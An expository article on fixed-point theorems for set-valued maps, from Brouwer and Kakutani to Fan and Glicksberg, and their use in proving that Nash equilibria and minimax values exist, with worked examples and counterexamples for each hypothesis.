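# Fixed-point theorems for set-valued best-response maps in games: Kakutani, Glicksberg and infinite strategy spaces

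## Games, best responses and fixed points

A Nash equilibrium of a game is a choice of one strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, provided that the players may randomise. The proof treats an equilibrium as a fixed point of the map that sends each combination of strategies to the players' best replies. Because a player can have several equally good replies, this map is set-valued, which means that it assigns a set of points to each point. A fixed point is then a point that belongs to its own image. Shizuo Kakutani had proved a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps in 1941. Two papers of 1952 extended it to infinite-dimensional spaces, which arise when a player can choose from a continuum of actions, such as every price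 between 0 and 1. Economists use the same theorems to prove that a market economy has equilibrium prices.

### Games and strategies

A game consists of finitely many players, a set Sᵢ of strategies for each player i, and a payoff function uᵢ for each player i. The payoff function assigns a number to every strategy profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ), a list with one strategy per player. Write x₋ᵢ for the same list without player i's entry. The profile x is a Nash equilibrium if

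uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy yᵢ in Sᵢ.

The condition concerns one player's change at a time. Two players who would both gain by switching together may still be in equilibrium.

The players choose simultaneously, but the definition also covers games played in turns, such as chess and poker. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, describes how von Neumann brought such games under the definition in 1928. He defined a strategy as a complete plan for every situation a player might face, so that each player makes a single choice before play begins, and he replaced deals of cards and rolls of dice with their expected values.

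A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy is a probability measure over actions. With two actions, a mixed strategy is described by the probability p of taking the first. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure strategies. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, gives two equivalent interpretations of these probabilities. Either a player randomises on each occasion, or a large population fills the player's role and a fraction p of its members always takes the first action.

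When players use mixed strategies, each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities. The payoff of a mixed strategy is therefore a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, which cannot exceed the largest of them. So to check for an equilibrium, it is enough to test deviations to pure strategies. For the same reason, a mixed strategy is optimal exactly when every action it plays with positive probability is optimal.

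### Matching pennies

Two players each lay down a coin. Player 1 wins one unit from player 2 if the coins match and pays one unit if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, since the loser would do better by turning their coin over.

Suppose that player 2 plays heads with probability q. Heads then earns player 1 an expected q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and tails earns 1 − 2q. If player 1 plays heads with probability p, the expected payoff is

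p(2q − 1) + (1 − p)(1 − 2q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

When q is below 1/2, the factor 2q − 1 is negative, so the best p is 0. When q is above 1/2, the best p is 1. At q = 1/2 the product is zero whatever p is, so every p in [0, 1] is a best response. The signs are reversed for player 2, as they are for player 1 in the version of the game in *CSC 200 Lecture Slides* (Borodin and Boutilier, 2014), where player 1 wins on a mismatch. The best q is 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 when p is above it, and at p = 1/2 every q is optimal.

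We can draw both sets of best responses in one square, with q on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical. Player 1's graph runs along the bottom edge from the left corner to the midpoint, straight up to the top edge, and along the top edge to the right corner. Player 2's graph starts at the bottom right corner, runs up the right edge to half height, crosses horizontally to the left edge, and runs up that edge to the top corner. The graphs meet only at the centre, (1/2, 1/2), where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so this is the only equilibrium. Each player's expected payoff there is zero, and each can guarantee zero by playing 1/2 whatever the opponent does.

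The graphs meet on the vertical piece of player 1's graph and the horizontal piece of player 2's, the only places where best responses are not unique. If we made each best response a function by breaking every tie in favour of heads, both functions would take only the values 0 and 1. Any mutual best response would then be a pair of pure strategies, and matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. Breaking both ties at 1/2 would keep the equilibrium, but we would have no reason to pick 1/2 without already knowing the answer. Keeping the whole set of optimal strategies avoids the choice.

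### Equilibrium as a fixed point

For a game with any number of players, let Bᵢ(x₋ᵢ) be the set of player i's optimal strategies against x₋ᵢ. The best-response map B sends a profile x to the set of all profiles in which each player's strategy is optimal against the others' strategies in x:

B(x) = B₁(x₋₁) × … × Bₙ(x₋ₙ).

The profile x belongs to B(x) if and only if each xᵢ belongs to Bᵢ(x₋ᵢ), meaning that no player i has a better strategy than xᵢ against the others. So the fixed points of B are exactly the Nash equilibria. Nash said that a profile y "counters" x if y lies in B(x), and he defined an equilibrium point as a profile that counters itself. This equivalence follows from the definitions and holds in every game, including games that have no equilibrium, so proving that an equilibrium exists takes further work.

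In matching pennies, B sends the centre (1/2, 1/2) to the entire square, which contains the centre, so the centre is a fixed point. Repeatedly applying the map from any other point does not lead there. From (p, q) = (1, 1), the best responses are (1, 0), then (0, 0), then (0, 1), then (1, 1) again, and the cycle repeats. Proving that a fixed point exists therefore need not give a procedure for reaching it.

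A game can also have several fixed points. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose between a concert and a lecture. If they go to different places, both get 0. At the concert Alice gets 2 and Bob 1, and at the lecture Alice gets 1 and Bob 2. The two best-response graphs cross three times, once where both go to the concert, once where both go to the lecture, and once at a mixed profile where each goes to their preferred event with probability 2/3. The mixed equilibrium gives each of them 2/3, less than either gets at either pure equilibrium. In a two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the same payoffs, but Nash pointed out that this need not hold in general.

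### The conditions in the theorems

Existence theorems put conditions on the strategy set, the best-response map and the payoffs. In Euclidean space, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded, like an interval with both endpoints. A sequence inside a compact set cannot go off to infinity or converge to a point outside the set. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a ring is not. The mixed strategies over finitely many actions form a compact, convex set, which is a large part of the reason for allowing them.

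A set-valued map F has a closed graph if, whenever xₖ → x, yₖ → y and each yₖ ∈ F(xₖ), the limit y lies in F(x). In other words, the graph contains all its limit points. Player 1's best-response map in matching pennies has this property. As q rises towards 1/2, the best response stays at 0, and 0 is still a best response at q = 1/2. If the image at 1/2 were {1/2} alone, the graph would be missing limit points such as (1/2, 0). On compact spaces, a closed graph is equivalent to upper hemicontinuity with closed values, which is how many textbooks state the condition. The image may suddenly become larger at a limit point, as it does at q = 1/2, but it must include the points that nearby images approach.

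F has convex values if each image F(x) contains the whole segment between any two of its points. When the graph is a plane figure, this means that every vertical slice is a single piece. If player 1's image at q = 1/2 were the pair {0, 1}, the graph would still be closed, but the slice there would be missing the points between 0 and 1, including the equilibrium.

The best-response map has convex values if each player's payoff is quasi-concave in that player's own strategy, meaning that the set of own strategies earning at least any given amount is convex. When strategies lie on a line, such a payoff has a single peak, possibly flat on top. A player's best responses are the strategies that earn at least the maximum, so they form a convex set. Expected payoffs in mixed strategies are quasi-concave because they are linear in a player's own probabilities.

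### Brouwer's theorem

The theorem beneath all the others concerns ordinary functions. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved it around 1910.

*Brouwer's theorem.* Let K be a nonempty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space. Every continuous function f from K to K has a fixed point, that is, a point x with f(x) = x.

In one dimension, K is a closed interval [a, b]. Let g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f(a) and f(b) lie in [a, b], g(a) ≥ 0 and g(b) ≤ 0. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(x) = 0 for some x in [a, b], which means f(x) = x. Graphically, a continuous curve that starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it must meet the diagonal. For example, the cosine maps [0, 1] into itself, with g(0) = 1 and g(1) ≈ −0.46, and its graph crosses the diagonal near x = 0.739.

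The argument does not carry over to the plane. On a line, f moves a point either right or left, and a continuous change from one to the other has to pass through zero. In the plane, the displacement can turn continuously from east to west without ever being zero. Proving that it must still be zero somewhere in the disc takes a combinatorial or topological argument. The theorem does not guarantee a unique fixed point, since the identity function fixes every point.

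Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly to matching pennies, because a best-response function jumps where the opponent plays heads with probability 1/2, however one breaks the tie. Kakutani's theorem avoids this problem by replacing the continuous function with a set-valued map that has a closed graph and nonempty convex values.

### From von Neumann to Glicksberg

The theorems grew out of two-person zero-sum games. Émile Borel, a French mathematician, introduced pure and mixed strategies in notes that he published from 1921. He showed, for symmetric games with three and with five pure strategies, that a player can always mix so as to avoid an expected loss, and he suspected that this would fail when the number of strategies was large. Von Neumann proved otherwise in 1928. If h(ξ, η) is player 1's expected payoff when the players use the mixed strategies ξ and η, the minimax theorem is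 the equation

max over ξ of min over η of h(ξ, η) = min over η of max over ξ of h(ξ, η).

The maximin value is the most that player 1 can guarantee, and the minimax value is the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. In matching pennies, these values are −1 and 1 with pure strategies only, and both are 0 with mixed strategies. For zero-sum games, the minimax theorem, which states that the two values are equal under mixed strategies, is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium.

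Von Neumann's proof ends by producing a number ξ that lies in an interval whose endpoints depend on ξ, so ξ is a fixed point of a set-valued map. The Princeton mathematicians Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker therefore described the proof as an extension of Brouwer's theorem. Kjeldsen objects that the 1928 paper never mentions fixed points, and that von Neumann recognised the connection only in 1937, in a paper on an expanding economy. In that paper he called his economic problem "oddly connected" with the one from game theory. Kjeldsen's historical argument is convincing, but Kuhn and Tucker were right about the mathematics.

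Von Neumann's 1937 paper contains an intersection lemma. Let S and T be nonempty compact convex sets in Euclidean space, and let V and W be closed subsets of S × T. Suppose that for every x in S the points y with (x, y) in V form a nonempty convex set, and that for every y in T the points x with (x, y) in W form a nonempty convex set. Then V and W have a point in common. The two best-response graphs in the matching-pennies square satisfy these conditions and meet at the centre. According to Simons's *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, Kakutani arrived at his fixed-point theorem by analysing von Neumann's proof.

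The minimax theorem for zero-sum games soon no longer needed a topological proof. Jean Ville published an algebraic one in 1938, and von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern adopted a similar proof in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Nash's theorem, published in 1950 in a paper about a page long, covered any finite number of players and payoffs that need not sum to zero, and its proof again used a fixed-point argument. Nash credited the mathematician David Gale with suggesting that Kakutani's theorem would simplify the proof.

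Nash's players had finitely many pure strategies, so their sets of mixed strategies were finite-dimensional. In 1952 Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to locally convex spaces, which are vector spaces with a topology in which every neighbourhood of zero contains a convex one. Terkelsen (1974), in *A short proof of Fan's fixed point theorem*, derived Fan's result from Brouwer's theorem in two pages. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved the same kind of extension with games in mind, and deduced that a game with compact strategy spaces and continuous payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

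## Kakutani's theorem and its proof from Brouwer's theorem

Kakutani (1941) proved his theorem, which Fan and Glicksberg later extended, in about a page in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*. He built a sequence of continuous functions from the set-valued map, applied Brouwer's theorem to each, and showed that a subsequence of their fixed points converges to a fixed point of the map. Brouwer's theorem has many proofs, and *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) contains one that the proof checker Lean has verified.

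### The theorem on a simplex

An r-dimensional simplex is the convex hull of r + 1 points that do not all lie in a flat of lower dimension. A segment, a triangle and a tetrahedron are the simplices of dimension 1, 2 and 3. If the vertices are v₀, …, vᵣ, every point x of the simplex is a weighted average

x = λ₀v₀ + … + λᵣvᵣ,

where the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and only one set of weights gives x. The mixed strategies over r + 1 actions form a simplex, with the probabilities as weights.

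*Kakutani's theorem.* Let S be a simplex, and let F assign to each point x of S a nonempty convex subset F(x) of S. If F has a closed graph, then some point x of S lies in F(x).

Kakutani called the closed-graph condition upper semi-continuity. He also required each F(x) to be closed, but this follows from the closed graph by taking the constant sequence xₖ = x in the definition. If every F(x) is a single point f(x), a closed graph implies that f is continuous. Otherwise some sequence xₖ → x would have images f(xₖ) that stay away from f(x). By compactness, a subsequence of these images would converge to some y ≠ f(x), and the limit (x, y) would be missing from the graph. Conversely, a continuous f has a closed graph, so Brouwer's theorem on a simplex is a special case of Kakutani's.

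### Kakutani's proof

We divide S into smaller simplices by repeated barycentric subdivision. One round cuts a segment at its midpoint, and cuts a triangle into six by joining its centre of gravity to the corners and to the midpoints of the sides. In r dimensions, each round shrinks the longest edge to at most r/(r + 1) of its previous length, so after enough rounds the pieces are as small as we like.

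After n rounds of subdivision, choose any point of F(v) at each vertex v and call it fₙ(v). Neighbouring vertices may receive points that are far apart. Then extend fₙ linearly over each small simplex, so that it sends the point with weights λ₀, …, λᵣ on the vertices to the average of the chosen points with the same weights. Two small simplices that share a face give the same values on it, because those values depend only on the vertices of the face. So fₙ is continuous, and it maps S into S because S is convex.

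By Brouwer's theorem, fₙ has a fixed point xₙ. Let v₀(n), …, vᵣ(n) be the vertices of a small simplex that contains xₙ, let λᵢ(n) be the weights of xₙ on them, and let yᵢ(n) be the point chosen from F(vᵢ(n)). Then

xₙ = λ₀(n)v₀(n) + … + λᵣ(n)vᵣ(n),

and, since fₙ(xₙ) = xₙ,

xₙ = λ₀(n)y₀(n) + … + λᵣ(n)yᵣ(n).

This does not yet put xₙ in F(xₙ), because the points yᵢ(n) come from the images of r + 1 different vertices.

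Now let n → ∞. The points xₙ and yᵢ(n) all lie in the compact set S, and the weights λᵢ(n) lie in [0, 1]. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem states that every bounded sequence in Euclidean space has a convergent subsequence. Wilkins (2018), in *Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria*, applies it to all 2r + 3 sequences at once, which is possible because their number does not depend on n. Along the resulting subsequence, xₙ → x*, yᵢ(n) → yᵢ and λᵢ(n) → λᵢ for every i. Since the small simplices shrink to zero size, every vertex vᵢ(n) also converges to x*.

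Each pair (vᵢ(n), yᵢ(n)) belongs to the graph of F, and these pairs converge to (x*, yᵢ). Since the graph is closed, it contains this limit, so yᵢ ∈ F(x*) for every i.

Taking limits in the second equation gives x* = λ₀y₀ + … + λᵣyᵣ, a weighted average of points of F(x*). Since F(x*) is convex, x* ∈ F(x*), which completes the proof.

The functions fₙ need not converge. At each stage, the proof uses only the behavior of fₙ on the small simplex that contains the fixed point.

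### The threshold map

The threshold map on [0, 1] sends every x below 0.7 to {1}, every x above 0.7 to {0}, and 0.7 to the interval [0, 1]. Its only fixed point is 0.7, since no x below 0.7 equals 1 and no x above it equals 0. *Fixed Point Theorems* (Nachbar, 2022) uses the same map with the jump at 1/2.

On an interval, barycentric subdivision produces grids of spacing 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Since 0.7 is never a grid point, the set-valued map has a single value at each vertex, and fₙ is 1 at grid points to the left of 0.7 and 0 at those to the right. In the cell that contains 0.7, fₙ falls linearly from 1 to 0. With spacing 1/4, that cell is [1/2, 3/4] and fₙ(x) = 3 − 4x there. Solving 3 − 4x = x gives the fixed point x = 3/5.

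| Spacing | Cell containing 0.7 | fₙ on that cell | Fixed point of fₙ | fₙ(0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | [1/2, 3/4] | 3 − 4x | 3/5 = 0.600 | 0.2 |
| 1/8 | [5/8, 3/4] | 6 − 8x | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.4 |
| 1/16 | [11/16, 3/4] | 12 − 16x | 12/17 ≈ 0.706 | 0.8 |
| 1/32 | [11/16, 23/32] | 23 − 32x | 23/33 ≈ 0.697 | 0.6 |
| 1/64 | [11/16, 45/64] | 45 − 64x | 9/13 ≈ 0.692 | 0.2 |

If the spacing is 1/N and the cell containing 0.7 ends at k/N, the fixed point is k/(N + 1). It lies in the same cell, so it differs from 0.7 by less than 1/N, and the fixed points converge to 0.7. The error does not shrink at every step. For example, it grows from about 0.003 at spacing 1/32 to about 0.008 at spacing 1/64.

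None of these approximate fixed points is a fixed point of the threshold map, which sends 3/5 to {1} and 12/17 to {0}. The approximating functions also do not converge at 0.7, where their values repeat the cycle 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, so 0.7 is not a fixed point of any of them. A single value could not equal the whole interval that the map assigns to 0.7 in any case.

The proof instead tracks the weights. At its fixed point x, fₙ averages the value 1 at the left end of the cell, with weight λ, and the value 0 at the right end, with weight 1 − λ. So λ = fₙ(x) = x. The weights are 3/5 and 2/5 at spacing 1/4, then 2/3 and 1/3, and they converge to 0.7 and 0.3. Both ends of the cell converge to 0.7. Because the graph is closed, the image of 0.7 contains both 1 and 0, and because the image is convex, it also contains 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

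On a grid of spacing 1/10, 0.7 is a vertex, and we may choose any value between 0 and 1 there. Choosing 0 gives the fixed point 7/11 ≈ 0.636, and choosing 1 gives 8/11 ≈ 0.727. The difference shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer, because each fixed point still lies in a cell that touches 0.7.

### From simplices to compact convex sets

In a game, each player's mixed strategies form a simplex, but the strategy profiles form a product of simplices, which is usually not a simplex. In matching pennies, the product is a square. Kakutani therefore added a corollary extending the theorem to any nonempty compact convex set X in Euclidean space.

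To prove it, we enclose X in a simplex S and let ρ send each point of S to the nearest point of X. Because X is closed and convex, this nearest point is unique, and ρ never increases the distance between two points. So ρ is a retraction of S onto X, meaning a continuous map from S to X that fixes every point of X.

Define G(x) = F(ρ(x)) for x in S. The images of G are nonempty and convex because those of F are. The graph of G is closed because if xₖ → x, yₖ → y and yₖ ∈ F(ρ(xₖ)), then ρ(xₖ) → ρ(x), so y ∈ F(ρ(x)). The theorem on the simplex gives a point x* in F(ρ(x*)). All images of F lie in X, so x* lies in X. Hence ρ(x*) = x* and x* ∈ F(x*).

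For the square [0, 1]², we can take the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The retraction replaces any coordinate above 1 with 1. A point outside the square cannot be a fixed point of G, since G sends it into the square. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* uses a similar device to extend Brouwer's theorem from one simplex to a product of simplices, then proves that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium.

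### Two closed sets that must meet

Kakutani first applied his theorem to give a short proof of von Neumann's intersection lemma for two closed subsets U and V of a product K × L of compact convex sets. By the lemma, U and V intersect if the sections Uₓ = {y : (x, y) ∈ U} and V^y = {x : (x, y) ∈ V} are nonempty and convex for every x in K and y in L.

For the proof, define a set-valued map on K × L by

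F(x, y) = V^y × Uₓ.

F has nonempty convex images. Its graph is closed because (x′, y′) lies in F(x, y) exactly when (x′, y) ∈ V and (x, y′) ∈ U, and U and V are closed. By the corollary there is a point (x*, y*) with x* ∈ V^{y*} and y* ∈ U_{x*}, so (x*, y*) lies in both V and U.

In a two-player game, let U be the set of profiles in which player 2's strategy is a best response, and let V be the set in which player 1's is. Then F is the best-response map, and the equilibria are the profiles in both U and V.

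Kakutani's theorem also follows from the lemma. Given a map F from X to itself that satisfies the hypotheses, take K = L = X, let U be the graph of F, and let V be the diagonal, the set of points (x, x). The sections of U are the images of F, and each section of V is a single point. The lemma gives a point (x, x) in both U and V, so x ∈ F(x). For the threshold map, the graph and the diagonal cross at (0.7, 0.7). Border (1985), in *Fixed point theorems for correspondences*, describes Kakutani's theorem as a special case of von Neumann's lemma. The two results are equally strong, since each implies the other. Kakutani contributed the fixed-point formulation and a simpler proof. His formulation handles any number of players directly, because a single best-response map on the set of profiles covers them all.

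### The minimax theorem

The second application is a more general minimax theorem than the one for finite zero-sum games. Let f be a continuous real function on K × L. Suppose that f is quasi-concave in x and quasi-convex in y, where quasi-convexity in y means that for every x and every number α the set of y with f(x, y) ≤ α is convex. Then the maximin and minimax values of f are equal.

Let U be the set of points (x, y) at which y minimises f(x, ·), and V the set at which x maximises f(·, y). The sections of U are nonempty because a continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum. They are convex for the same reason that the best responses are when a payoff is quasi-concave. U is closed: if f(xₖ, yₖ) ≤ f(xₖ, z) for every k and every z in L, the same inequality holds in the limit. The same reasoning applies to V. So U and V have a common point (x*, y*), and there

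min over y of max over x of f ≤ max over x of f(x, y*) = f(x*, y*) = min over y of f(x*, y) ≤ max over x of min over y of f.

The opposite inequality holds for every function, since a player who knows the other's choice does at least as well moving second as moving first. The two values are therefore equal, and (x*, y*) is a saddle point, meaning that neither player can improve their outcome by changing strategy alone.

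For example, let f(x, y) = x − x² − y + y² + xy on the unit square. For fixed y, f is largest at x = (1 + y)/2, and for fixed x it is smallest at y = (1 − x)/2. So U and V are line segments that cross at (3/5, 1/5), where f equals 1/5. The maximin and the minimax also equal 1/5.

The 1928 theorem already covered continuous functions that are quasi-concave in one variable and quasi-convex in the other, as Kjeldsen points out, but only on simplices and similar sets of weights. Kakutani's version allows any compact convex sets. In *On von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, Nikaido (1954) derived the minimax theorem from Brouwer's theorem for strategy spaces of any dimension, without a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps.

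### Von Neumann's proof of 1937

Von Neumann needed the lemma for an economic model, which the 1937 paper describes and which appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945). At unit intensity, process i uses up a quantity aᵢⱼ of good j and produces a quantity bᵢⱼ of it. If xᵢ is the intensity of process i and yⱼ the price of good j, the ratio of the value of output to the value of input is

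φ(x, y) = Σ bᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ / Σ aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ,

where both sums run over all i and j. Von Neumann looked for a saddle point of φ, at which the intensities maximise the ratio and the prices minimise it. Its value there is both the factor by which the economy grows in each period and the interest factor. When every aᵢⱼ is 1 and the intensities and prices each sum to one, the denominator is 1, and φ is the expected payoff in a zero-sum game.

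In general φ is not linear in x, so von Neumann could not treat it as an expected payoff. But where the denominator is positive, φ(x, y) ≥ c exactly when Σ (bᵢⱼ − c aᵢⱼ)xᵢyⱼ ≥ 0. For fixed prices y, this condition is linear in x, so the intensities that satisfy it form a convex set. Hence φ is quasi-concave in x, and by the same argument quasi-convex in y.

To prove the lemma, von Neumann approximated U and V separately. For each x, we choose a point of Uₓ, such as its centre of gravity. This choice may jump as x varies, so we average the points chosen at nearby x′, using an integral with weights max(0, ε − |x − x′|). The result is a continuous function g from K to L. Von Neumann then showed that, for any δ > 0, the whole graph of g lies within distance δ of U if ε is small enough. This step uses the convexity of the sections and the closedness of U.

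The same construction gives a continuous function h from L to K such that every point (h(y), y) lies within δ of V. The composite x ↦ h(g(x)) maps K continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point x. The point (x, g(x)) then lies within δ of both U and V. The two sets are therefore less than 2δ apart for every positive δ, so the distance between them is zero. Since both sets are compact, they must intersect.

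Kakutani remarked that his own proof was simpler because von Neumann's used integrals. He replaces the integral with linear interpolation from finitely many vertices, and the two functions g and h with a single map on K × L. He also does not need to show that a whole graph stays close to U, because he examines only the small simplex around each fixed point. An integral requires the chosen points to vary measurably with x, a condition that von Neumann does not discuss, whereas Kakutani's proof works with any choice of points.

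### Other routes to the theorem

Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result about labelled subdivisions, gives a short proof of Brouwer's theorem. Nachbar writes the points of a simplex as lists of nonnegative coordinates that sum to one, and labels each vertex v of a subdivision with the number of a coordinate that f reduces. By the lemma, the vertices of some small simplex carry all the labels. As the subdivision gets finer, these simplices have a limit point x*, and no coordinate of f(x*) exceeds the corresponding coordinate of x*. Since the coordinates of both points sum to one, f(x*) = x*.

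The same labelling fails for set-valued maps. Suppose F sends every point of a triangle to the edge where the third coordinate is zero, so its fixed points are the points of that edge. Take a small triangle near the centre, where all coordinates are about 1/3. At its vertices we may choose the image points (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), which permit the labels 1, 2 and 3. The small triangle then carries every label although it is far from any fixed point. The labels come from different points of the image, and no single point need satisfy all three inequalities. Shmalo (2018), in *Combinatorial Proof of Kakutani's Fixed Point Theorem*, solved this problem by restricting the labels inside the region as well as on its boundary. Every completely labelled piece then approximates a fixed point, and the proof does not use Brouwer's theorem.

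Nachbar proves Kakutani's theorem by surrounding the graph of F with an open tube of width 1/t and using Ernest Michael's selection theorem to find a continuous function whose graph lies inside the tube. Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point of each such function. As t grows, a subsequence of these points converges, and the limit is a fixed point of F because the graph is closed. This proof is shorter than Kakutani's, but it relies on Michael's theorem, whereas Kakutani's interpolation on a simplex is elementary. A later proof finds the fixed point through the equilibria of two-player imitation games.

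Gourdel, Le Van and colleagues (2026), in *Hartman–Stampacchia theorems, Gale–Nikaidô–Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems*, prove that Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems are equivalent to a result about inequalities. For a continuous function f from a compact convex set K into the surrounding Euclidean space, the Hartman–Stampacchia theorem gives a point u in K such that

⟨v − u, f(u)⟩ ≤ 0 for every v in K,

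where the brackets denote the inner product. In other words, no point of K lies further than u in the direction f(u). The set-valued version gives a point x in K and a vector z in the image of x with ⟨v − x, z⟩ ≤ 0 for every v in K. To obtain Kakutani's theorem, apply it to the map x ↦ F(x) − x. Then z = y − x for some y in F(x), and since y lies in K we may take v = y. The inequality becomes |y − x|² ≤ 0, so y = x and x ∈ F(x).

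Gourdel and colleagues prove the set-valued version by taking weighted averages of chosen image points, as von Neumann did, but with finite sums. The number of points in such an average can grow as the approximation improves, which would prevent them from taking a limit. They avoid this with Carathéodory's theorem, since any such average of points in N-dimensional space is also an average of at most N + 1 of them. Kakutani did not need this step, because a point of a small r-dimensional simplex is already an average of its r + 1 vertices.

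## What each hypothesis of Kakutani's theorem does

Kakutani's theorem assumes that the domain is compact and convex, and that the map has nonempty values, convex values and a closed graph. If we drop any one of these five hypotheses, some map that satisfies the other four has no fixed point.

Each such map F also gives a game without an equilibrium in pure strategies. Give player 2 the payoff −|x − y|², so that player 2's only best response is to copy player 1, and choose player 1's payoff so that the best responses to y are the points of F(y). The equilibria are the pairs (x, x) with x ∈ F(x). In *From Imitation Games to Kakutani*, McLennan and Tourky (2005) prove Kakutani's theorem from finite games in which one player tries to match the other.

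### Closed graph

Kakutani's proof uses the closed graph and the convex values only in its last two steps. Because the graph is closed, the limits of the image points chosen near x* lie in F(x*). This set is convex, so it also contains the weighted average of those limits, which is x*.

If the threshold map's value at 0.7 is changed to {1}, the map sends every x up to 0.7 to 1 and every larger x to 0. Its only values are 0 and 1, and it exchanges them, so it has no fixed point. Its graph is not closed, because it contains the points (0.7 + 1/k, 0) but not their limit (0.7, 0). The proof still produces x* = 0.7 as the average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, but 0 no longer belongs to F(0.7).

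Suppose player 1 receives x(0.7 − y) and player 2's best response is to copy player 1. Every x earns zero against y = 0.7, and the equilibrium is (0.7, 0.7). If player 1 instead receives x when y ≤ 0.7 and −x when y > 0.7, the best response to 0.7 is 1 alone. The best-response map is then the original threshold map, and the game has no equilibrium. Mixed strategies do not help, because player 2's only best response to a mixed strategy is its mean, and player 1 has a single best response to that mean, either 0 or 1. Player 1's payoff is linear in x but jumps as y passes 0.7. Continuous payoffs prevent this failure because they give the best-response map a closed graph.

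### Convex values and the distance game

If F(0.7) = {0, 1}, the graph is closed, but 0.7 is still not a fixed point. The last step of the proof fails because F(0.7) contains 0 and 1 but not their average.

We can undo both changes by adding the missing limit point to {1}, which gives {0, 1}, and then filling in the segment, which gives [0, 1]. In Euclidean space, the same two operations turn any map with nonempty values on a compact convex set into one that satisfies Kakutani's hypotheses. The enlarged map therefore has a fixed point, but if F was a best-response map, the added points need not be best responses.

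In the distance game, two players choose x and y in [0, 1], and player 2 pays player 1 (x − y)². Player 2's only best response is y = x. Player 1's best response is the endpoint further from y, which is 1 if y < 1/2 and 0 if y > 1/2. If y = 1/2, both endpoints are optimal and give player 1 a payoff of 1/4, while x = 1/2 gives 0.

At a pure equilibrium y would equal x, so x would have to be a best response to itself. But player 1's best response to 0 is 1, the best response to 1 is 0, and the best responses to 1/2 are 0 and 1. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, although the strategy sets are compact and convex and the payoffs are continuous. This happens only because player 1's payoff is not quasi-concave in x; player 2's payoff −(x − y)² is concave in y.

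No pure profile is even close to an equilibrium. At any profile (x, y), player 2 can gain (x − y)² by copying player 1, and player 1 can gain max(y², (1 − y)²) − (x − y)² by moving to the endpoint farther from y. These gains sum to max(y², (1 − y)²), which is at least 1/4, so one player can always gain at least 1/8. In pure strategies, the maximin value is 0, since player 2 can match any x, and the minimax value is 1/4, which player 2 secures by choosing 1/2. An equilibrium does exist if player 1 may toss a coin between 0 and 1.

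### Nonempty values

Suppose a single player chooses x in [0, 1] and receives x if x < 1 and 0 if x = 1. The player can earn any amount below 1 but cannot earn 1, so no strategy is optimal and the best-response map sends every point to the empty set. The map's graph is empty, hence closed, and the empty set is convex, so the map satisfies every hypothesis except nonempty values. The proof of the theorem fails at its first step, where we choose an image point at each vertex of a triangulation. The payoff is quasi-concave, but it is discontinuous at x = 1, where it drops to 0.

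A map can also have empty values on only part of its domain. Let F(x) be {1} for x ≤ 0.3, {0} for x ≥ 0.7 and empty in between. F has a closed graph but no fixed point. Wilkins shows that if a map into a compact set has a closed graph, the points where its values are nonempty form a closed set, so such a map on an interval cannot be empty at only one point.

### Compact domain

The function f(x) = (x + 1)/2 maps [0, 1) into itself, but f(x) = x only at x = 1, which is outside the domain. The proof fails when it needs a convergent subsequence of approximate fixed points. If we cut the domain off at 1 − 1/n and replace any larger value of f with 1 − 1/n, Brouwer's theorem applies, and the only fixed point is 1 − 1/n. These points converge to 1 as n grows, so no subsequence has a limit in [0, 1).

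In the corresponding game, player 1 receives −(x − (1 + y)/2)² and player 2's best response is to copy player 1. If both choose 1 − δ, player 1 can gain only δ²/4 by deviating, so the game has approximate equilibria with arbitrarily small gains from deviating, but no exact equilibrium. On an unbounded domain, even approximate fixed points can fail to exist. For example, the function x + 1 on [0, ∞) moves every point by 1.

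### Convex domain

A quarter turn of a circle is continuous and moves every point. The circle is compact and each image is a single point, so the only hypothesis that fails is the convexity of the domain. The entry *Kakutani theorem* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics states the theorem for every nonempty compact subset of Euclidean space, and the quarter turn shows that this version is false.

Kakutani's linear interpolation fails on the circle because the average of two nearby points lies inside the circle. His corollary for other domains does not apply either, since it needs a retraction from a simplex onto the domain. Border's *Fixed point theory* uses Brouwer's theorem to show that there is no retraction r from the disc onto its boundary circle. If r existed, x ↦ −r(x) would map the disc continuously into itself and have a fixed point z = −r(z). Then z would lie on the circle, so r(z)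 = z and z = −z, which is impossible.

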